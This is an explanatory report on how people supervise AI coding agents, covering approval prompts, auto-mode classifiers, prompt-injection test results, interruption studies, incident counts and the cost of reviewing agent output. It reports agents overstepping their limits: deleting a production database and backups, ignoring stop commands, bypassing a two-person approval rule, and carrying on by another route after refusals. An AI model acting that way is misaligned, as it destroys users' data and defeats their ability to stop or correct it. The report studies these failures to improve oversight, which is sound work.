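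People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. When a model let the plainly harmless actions through and left people ten prompts to answer, they blocked 53.9%.

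Different conditions probably explain much of the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan described each action in everyday language, the whole day had only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. A developer may see one dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones, in notation that takes effort to read. Yan's cases were also partly matters of taste. Among people asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

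Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules beforehand. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions while the agent worked, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time. Yan recruited some of this group separately, after the random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little.

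Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

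These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. The comparison is skewed if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps based on the task. The gap held at every level of severity, which makes it harder to dismiss, but auto mode may not have caused it.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted text succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode's checks off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

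### What the prompt shows

A person or classifier reviewing a command can't judge effects that depend on a file they haven't seen. For example, a command to clean up and rebuild a program may follow instructions stored in another file, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on 682 tasks in which an agent could easily do harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval step, a far smaller benefit than the tester experiment suggests. The researchers used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, and they ran the unchecked agent in different software, so the figures don't describe auto mode as Anthropic sells it. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with a system that first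 ran each command in a disposable copy of the project and showed the approving model what had changed, harm fell to 10.0%. A disposable copy can't help with effects outside it, such as an email the agent has already sent.

People also benefit from seeing consequences. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send the auditor only summary totals. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the file name look fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

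With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps lowered it to 32.5%. Volunteers approved 24.2% when the prompt gave the same facts as the log but arranged them around a statement of what the action would do with the data. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, so most of the demonstrated gain came from showing more information.

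The median decision took 33 seconds with the better prompt, up from 16 seconds with the conventional one. Volunteers also rated the work as more demanding and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests (85.8% instead of 91.7%). A developer who gets 100 such prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them at that pace. It makes sense to reserve these prompts for the few actions with serious consequences and use another mechanism for the rest.

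### Auto mode as the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual approval is still the default for runs started by a script, for programs built with Anthropic's agent toolkit, and in the configuration for American health-privacy rules.

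The evidence favours the change for people who would otherwise approve prompts without reading them, but it gives much less support for replacing a careful reviewer. Anthropic described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and when it changed the default it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Adding the new column to the shop's database is such a change, since a mistake could damage customers' orders.

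A firm that relies on people to approve an agent's proposals can check whether those reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal, and occasionally showing them a wrong proposal that the system will block even if they approve it. This is a small version of the tester experiment, using the firm's own staff and work.

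### From approving to interrupting

A user can also let the agent act and interrupt when it goes wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that people do this more as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often than newcomers.

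Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Newcomers who approve each action beforehand have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users watch and intervene when something looks wrong. But users who no longer see approval prompts can't refuse actions at those prompts, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. Some interruptions also aren't corrections. In 17% of cases people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the technology news site The Decoder concluded that they "don't intervene much more often".

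People also correct an agent after it stops. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions gathered outside Anthropic, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns but objected to its response after about 46% of their prompts. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. But Anthropic found that on complex tasks its agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In both cases, users who wait for the agent to ask will miss much that they would want to correct.

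Experienced users do seem to remain involved, but we don't know whether they supervise better. A user might interrupt ten times over style and miss a harmful deletion. To find out, researchers would need to know what share of harmful actions users stop before they take effect, which an interruption rate doesn't measure. Anthropic's data from other companies' agents also shows a worrying pattern, in which people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model used to estimate them sometimes labeled tool calls as having human involvement when there was none.

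Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The tester experiment supports Anthropic's objection to requiring approval for every action. But monitoring works as an alternative only if the user can still stop the agent in time.

### When stopping comes too late

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 publicly reported incidents and identified 12 kinds of failure between people and AI systems. A person took part in each step in 453 of the incidents, and the system did more of the work alone in the other 242. Four of these kinds of failure concern the ability to limit, stop or undo an action, and one incident can involve several kinds.

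| Failure | Person involved at each step | System working more independently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| The problem was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Nobody could undo or properly repair the harm | 22 | 20 | 42 |

The sharpest contrast is in lack of time, which appears in 22% of the incidents with more independent systems and about 1% of the others. In one case, a coding agent doing a routine task for the company PocketOS used an access key obtained for managing web domains. The key also allowed the deletion of production data, and the agent erased the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study typically needed 16 seconds to answer even the simplest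 prompt.

Users can't always stop an agent, even when they have time to intervene. A director of alignment research at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin deleting her email. According to Yan, she had told it to confirm before acting. It ignored repeated commands to stop from her phone, so she had to get to her computer to end the program. By then she had permanently lost more than 200 messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that users could not easily steer or stop 5 of them once the agents had started, including 2 of the 5 agents that operate a web browser.

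Approval steps can fail in similar ways. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve a production change. It then deleted and recreated a working environment, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues argue from such cases that an approval step is another point where human involvement can fail: an agent can skip the step, the step may be missing for the one action that matters, or the person may approve without looking.

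A refusal can also be ambiguous. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Refusing a command may mean "find another way" or "don't do this at all", and most prompts have a single button for both. It is safer to tell the agent which one is meant.

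The incident counts come from press reports and public databases, which over-represent dramatic failures and miss the ones firms catch quietly, so they can't be used to estimate how often any failure happens. The incidents with more independent systems are mostly recent, and that category combines users who approved a plan first with users who saw only a final summary. But nine seconds is too short for anyone to intervene, however closely they are watching.

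Protection against fast or irreversible actions therefore has to be in place before the run begins. The shop's developer can give the agent a database account without permission to delete, keep a backup where the agent can't reach it, and have the agent test the new column on a copy of the data first. Then the developer can read the one command that changes the live database and run it personally.

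## Checking the finished work

Suppose the developer has added the new column, and the agent reports that the tax change is complete and all the tests pass. Someone has to decide whether to accept the work. The report is weak evidence that the work is correct, because an agent that had rounded the tax wrongly could send the same report.

### A review in five steps

For the web shop, a review could go in this order:

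1. Restate the request before reading the agent's summary. The shop should charge the delivery country's rate, round the tax once per invoice, and leave past orders alone.
2. Find what changed. A diff, which compares the old and new versions of each file, shows every edit, including any in files that have nothing to do with tax.
3. Seek evidence that could show the result wrong. This means choosing a case in which a correct program and a faulty one would give different answers.
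4. Check side effects. The agent may have left test orders in the database, or changed a calculation that the monthly sales report also uses.
5. Accept the work, return it with a specific fault to correct, or discard it and start again.

Restating the request helps most with omissions, because it gives the reviewer a list of requirements to look for. An agent's summary covers what the agent did, so a requirement it forgot probably won't appear there. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, explains that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. AI reviewers have the same difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. Between them, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information.

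People may also judge less independently once they have seen the machine's answer. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, a researcher reports that people who saw an AI recommendation first deferred to it more, and that physicians did too.

The third step takes the most thought. Trial orders for one item at €0.99 can't reveal the rounding fault, however many the developer places, because at a 20% rate the tax comes to 20 cents with or without it. An order for three such items can reveal it, because the tax should be 59 cents and the faulty program charges 60.

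A diff shows only changes to files, so the fourth step also has to cover anything the agent did elsewhere, such as sending an email or changing a record. The last step depends on the kind of fault. If the program rounds in the wrong place, the developer can return it with the three-item order as an example. If the agent assumed throughout that listed prices include tax, correcting the brief and starting again is probably easier.

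### Why a correction needs a new review

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that whenever they asked an agent to fix something, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts too, sometimes unnecessarily. A diff against the last version they reviewed shows what the agent changed. This reduces how much they have to read, but it isn't a complete check, because a correction can make an unchanged line wrong.

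Suppose the shop's refund code pays back the price and tax of each returned item, rounded per item. Refunds match the invoice as long as the invoice also rounds per item. The developer then has the agent correct the invoice so that it rounds only once. A customer who buys three €0.99 items now pays €3.56 but gets back €3.57 by returning them one at a time. The refund code doesn't appear in the new diff because nobody changed it.

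After a correction, the reviewer has to repeat the trial cases that passed before and check what else depends on the part that changed. Writing those cases down during the first review helps, because without a record, several rounds of small corrections can take more checking than the original work did.

### When nothing looks wrong

The rounding fault is a silent defect, an error in finished work that produces no failed test, error message or other visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find such defects. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, eight of them students, about times they had accepted an AI's work without checking it carefully.

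The interviewees checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this on purpose, but others realised only afterwards, like one who started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. One interviewee pointed out that a long exchange with an agent can be mindless if the user types little except "yes", "no" or a request to fix something, so the number of messages in a session is poor evidence that anybody evaluated the work.

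The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people aged 19 to 35 each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent produced correct code for two functions and code with a silent defect for another two. For the remaining two, it made an error that caused the supplied checks to fail, with a comment exposing the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

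Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied by task. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged two classes when one began just as the other ended.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got. The counts for each outcome follow from their figures.

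| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after testing a relevant risk | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

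In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did something beyond the supplied checks, so most of those who missed a defect had made some extra effort. More than half of the misses came from general checking, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In the billing task, entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown the fault, because the total should be zero. General checking or a test with a cancelled charge might not have. Four people recognised a defect but failed to fix it, which is another reason to review corrections.

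### What the successful reviewers did differently

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of the difference is presumably the time the repair took. On the tasks where they resolved the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% compared with 43%), which would fit with reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. Smart glasses and a watch recorded where participants looked and how their hearts and breathing responded, but these measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

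Participants' confidence was no guide either. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the task where they caught it. A reviewer deciding whether to look again would therefore do better to ask whether they had been as careful as usual than whether they felt confident.

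More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from just six people. Feedback seems more promising. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better and more often recognised what the results meant. Some of the improvement may come from practice, and one participant said that failing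 a task had made them suspect a trap, which people seldom do in ordinary work.

We can't infer from the experiment what share of defects developers miss at work. The functions were short, the researchers chose the defects, and one participant put in less effort because little was at stake. Real work is harder in one respect, because the experiment's task descriptions stated every requirement and ordinary requests seldom do.

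### Checking AI drafts in medicine

Doctors who check AI-written drafts have similar trouble. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians answered 18 messages from fictitious patients. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

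Physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without edits, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, while 75% of the group considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. No real patient depended on the replies in this simulation. But the physicians were working in their own profession, so lack of training doesn't explain the result as easily as it might among beginners in Python.

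Expertise helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

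People can also fail to use evidence they already have, like the five programmers who produced evidence of a defect and missed it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians decided whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. In one experiment the treatment didn't work for anybody, and the physicians didn't notice.

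Reviewers do much better when they have something definite to compare the draft with. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewer of such a note can check whether it matches what the clinician said. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small test in which one AI-drafted discharge note recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. All but the least experienced of the six physicians removed these entries.

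People also miss errors in work done by humans. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI in research, cites a trial in which 203 scientific peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly.

### Whether a better display helps

If reviewers look in the wrong places, a clearer account of the agent's work might show them where to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots.

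In the first study, participants ran tasks with this ordinary display. One of nine attempts to order a pizza produced the wrong result, as did five of ten attempts to list tuna appetisers from a recipe site. The participant whose pizza order was wrong had read in the log that the agent added three items to the cart, when it had added only two.

The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts failed. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

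The second study tested three summaries of a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation display gave a short written justification, with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification display listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

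| Display | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so some of these differences may come from the tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that they would have followed a similar one. A flowchart can show that the agent visited sensible pages in a sensible order without showing that it misread one of them.

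For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record of the run. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if unknown and a red cross if contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this display for four and the ordinary one for the rest.

Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two good answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. When they recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one, though this difference could be due to chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out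 of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the new one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have made people more confident in wrong answers. The researchers filled in the display by hand from the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The list of assumptions seems more useful, because it gives the user something to disagree with. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent had assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the ticket price.

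A warning that doesn't depend on the agent's own account may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others for their diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both the accuracy figure and the ratings, it's unclear which one helped.

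### Trusting the plan or the tests

Few people will go through all five steps for every change. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used four shortcuts. The researchers regard these as necessary because there is more work than anyone could check fully. Each shortcut is reasonable in some circumstances.

Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One looked at the plan and the result and said of the steps between them, "I don't care what it does in between." This is reasonable when the plan is detailed and the result would clearly show any departure from it. For example, a developer who asked for a table of tax rates can see whether the result includes one.

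The shortcut fails when the agent departs from the plan without any visible sign, or follows it badly. For example, the code can round every item when the plan was to round once per invoice. Relying on the plan here is much the same mistake as accepting an answer because the process looked reasonable. A quick remedy is to find the code that carries out each of the plan's few most important lines.

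Others treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people reviewed the tests and were sure they covered everything the designers wanted. The argument is sound, but that condition is hard to meet, especially if the agent wrote the tests. Reading what the tests check is safer than only confirming that they passed. For the shop, the developer can look for a test with a three-item invoice and ask the accountant what the total should be.

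### Skimming, and a plot that looked right

Developers also skimmed the work. One looked through the names and inputs of all the functions before releasing code and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. Another had an agent diagram how data moved through a large change, to check whether the main parts were there and connected. Skimming can reveal a missing or unnecessary part, and it works best when the reviewer already knows what a failure would look like.

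Passi and Singh observed a good check of this kind in a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to label whether a leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment in a video of a walking fly. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the positions of the left and right front legs, a check that takes seconds for anybody who knows that a walking fly's legs alternate. If the two lines rise and fall together, something has already gone wrong in the data.

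But the graph can look right when the method is wrong. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. An agent that passes data between them without allowing for this shifts every label by one frame, to the wrong moment of the fly's movement. The code still runs without an error, and the legs still alternate on the graph. To find the fault, the scientist would have to compare a few labels with the video. In the same laboratory, the average calculated from a single fly had also looked acceptable, though it was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

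Skimming is also unlikely to expose a fabricated legal citation, which can have a plausible case name, court and year. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings containing fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year despite penalties from the courts. The reviewer has to look up each case and read it to check whether it supports the argument. That is harder for people representing themselves if they can't afford a subscription to a legal database.

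### Deferring in unfamiliar areas

The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent on subjects the developer didn't know. One interviewee usually had to trust the model when it used a code library they didn't know. This is reasonable for a prototype, or when a mistake would show up quickly and do little harm. Otherwise it is risky, because the reviewer can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one.

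Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is some evidence, but less than agreement between two independent people would be. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that models trained on similar data share errors. The two agents also lack the same facts because they were given the same prompt.

The developer needs somebody who knows the subject, but that person doesn't have to read the code. The accountant can look at a dozen invoices from the new version, including one for a refund, one for a foreign customer and one for three €0.99 items, and say which are wrong.

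## What the checking costs in time, mistakes and skill

The accountant spends part of an afternoon checking a dozen invoices. Delegating a task is worthwhile only if the agent saves more time than people spend briefing it, checking its work and dealing with the errors they miss.

### An account of one task

The time saved is the time the task would take by hand, minus the time spent on briefing, checking and repair. Nobody knows beforehand whether a repair will be needed, so the calculation uses the average repair time, which is the chance of a repair multiplied by the time it would take. The figures below are invented for a job about the size of the shop's tax change.

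| Item | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Doing the task by hand | 120 |
| Briefing the agent | −10 |
| Checking the result | −25 |
| Expected repair (a 30% chance of 40 minutes) | −12 |
| Time saved | 73 |

The table leaves out the errors that nobody finds. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's work contains a serious error, *d* the detection rate (the share of such errors that the reviewer finds), and *L* the loss in minutes when one gets through. Then:

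net gain = time saved − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

With *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, one task in 20 ends with an undetected error, so the expected loss is 0.05*L*. This loss cancels out the 73 minutes saved if *L* is 1,460 minutes, or about three working days. If *L* is larger, the developer should have done the job by hand. An invoice that is a cent out will probably cause a smaller loss, but charging several hundred customers the wrong country's rate could easily cause a larger one.

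The same sum shows when extra checking is worthwhile. If 15 more minutes raised the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected loss would fall by 0.03*L*, so the extra checking would save time on average if the loss from a missed error exceeded 500 minutes.

The formula is slightly biased against the agent because it leaves out the developer's own errors. If the developer working alone would let a serious error through 2% of the time, using the agent adds only three percentage points to that risk, and the threshold rises to about 2,430 minutes.

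The research group Epoch AI also points out that comparing actual time with the time the same code would have taken by hand overstates the gain if nobody would have written that code by hand. For example, a developer who has an agent build a report nobody had asked for hasn't saved the two days it would have taken by hand.

### Measured time

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured AI's net effect on working time, including the time spent checking its output. They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

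The developers reported their own task times, but the researchers also labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. On a two-hour task, 9% is about 11 minutes, so checking probably explains only part of the slowdown.

Those developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models far weaker than those of late 2026. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were now 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

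METR considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low. It had cut the pay to $50 an hour, and some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Some also worked on something else while the agent ran and couldn't say how long each task had taken. AI probably speeds up such developers now, but the experiment can't show by how much.

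That last difficulty affects any estimate of checking time. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers watched the agent live for 84% of their prompts and read its explanations or changes after 75% of its responses. If the shop's developer watches a half-hour run from start to finish, checking takes 55 minutes instead of 25, and the saving falls from 73 minutes to 43.

### What happened to one company's review queue

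In larger firms, a colleague usually reviews a developer's pull request, or proposed code change, before it joins the shared code. Developers already spent 10–15% of their time on code review, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output. The company supplied the logs but took no part in the analysis.

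By the end, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

After the order to double output, pull requests the company had labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance. The comparison was between changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The time includes hours when a change sat in a queue, so reviewers didn't necessarily work 20% longer on each one.

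The company thus avoided much of the burden of checking by checking less. If this had let many more errors through, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones should have risen, but it fell slightly. That is some evidence that obvious failures didn't become much more common, but we can infer little from it about silent defects.

Other evidence is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied were accepted faster on average than those from people, although requests from four of the five drew more comments. Developers may give agents easier jobs, which would explain the speed. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that accepted agent requests whose descriptions badly mismatched the code took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours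 for the rest. Only 115 accepted requests had such descriptions, but the link between mismatch and delay remained after the researchers allowed for the size and type of change.

The time people spend repairing agents' work is harder to measure than the time they spend reviewing it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 real agent sessions in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into the users' saved work. That figure doesn't show how much time users spent on the discarded code, which they might have rejected at a glance or after half an hour of trying to make it work.

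### What people report

Surveys reach far more people than experiments, but the 2025 trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI saved them time. In a later survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier result in mind.

Developers consistently describe a shift from writing code to checking it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same developers twice, and in the second survey 82% said they spent less time writing code. On average, they reported spending less time on each of six tasks except reviewing. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code.

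Evidence on office work comes from a survey of 3,200 employees who use AI at large firms, which the software company Workday (2026) paid for. Workday reported that correcting, rewriting and verifying AI output used up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved. In the invented example, checking and repair take a roughly similar share, 37 of the 110 minutes that remain after briefing, or 34%. But Workday sells AI products, and in its announcement it blames the rework on "generic tools" and presents its own as the remedy.

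Checking can also be tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 American workers by Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on using AI. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had at some time felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. People who used several tools or supervised several agents were most at risk. The question named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge whether AI or something else at work had tired them.

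Other developers find the work less demanding than before. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey that JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, ran among 412 of its employees. Among technical staff who evaluated a coding agent, 51% said agents had reduced their mental load and 31% said they had increased it.

These ratings were almost unrelated to how many hours people thought they had saved. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". Measuring only the time saved would miss that fatigue. Part of the strain may come from doing more work in total. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitoring company ActivTrak logged more time in every category of work after 10,584 users adopted AI.

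### Understanding and skill

People who delegate a task also miss the practice of doing it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects understanding. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Some students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody told the students that they would be asked questions afterwards.

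People who had the agent finished sooner and built more accurate games. But they scored much lower on questions about what their code contained and how it worked, even though they could review every edit and read the agent's summaries.

Next, all the students added features to their games with only the chatbot's help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but they had started from better programs. When the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of each student's first version, those who had used the agent did worse.

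Among participants who had the agent, novices submitted games as accurate as the experts' but understood them less well. Working code is therefore poor evidence that the person who submitted it could judge the next change. Students who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically also understood less, though this may be partly because the students who chose to work that way already differed from the rest.

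*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes the other controlled study, a randomised trial in which Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers do a learning task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they didn't finish the task significantly faster. Those who delegated to the AI scored lowest.

Both experiments show what people fail to learn during one piece of work, but not whether experienced people lose a skill they already had, which would take months or years to measure. Evidence from outside software doesn't show this either. In an MIT study described by the technology careers site Built In, 54 people wrote essays over four months with ChatGPT, with Google or unaided, while researchers recorded their brain activity. Mitchell and colleagues cite its finding that brain connectivity was weaker among people who used a language model. That finding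 is about brain activity during the task, so it doesn't show whether those people could still spot a bad argument.

If delegation erodes skill, the harm appears in later tasks. Suppose the shop's developer gradually loses track of how the tax code works, and the detection rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent is no worse and each task still seems to save 73 minutes, but the loss at which delegation stops being worthwhile drops from 1,460 minutes to about 1,040.

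### Whether people will adapt

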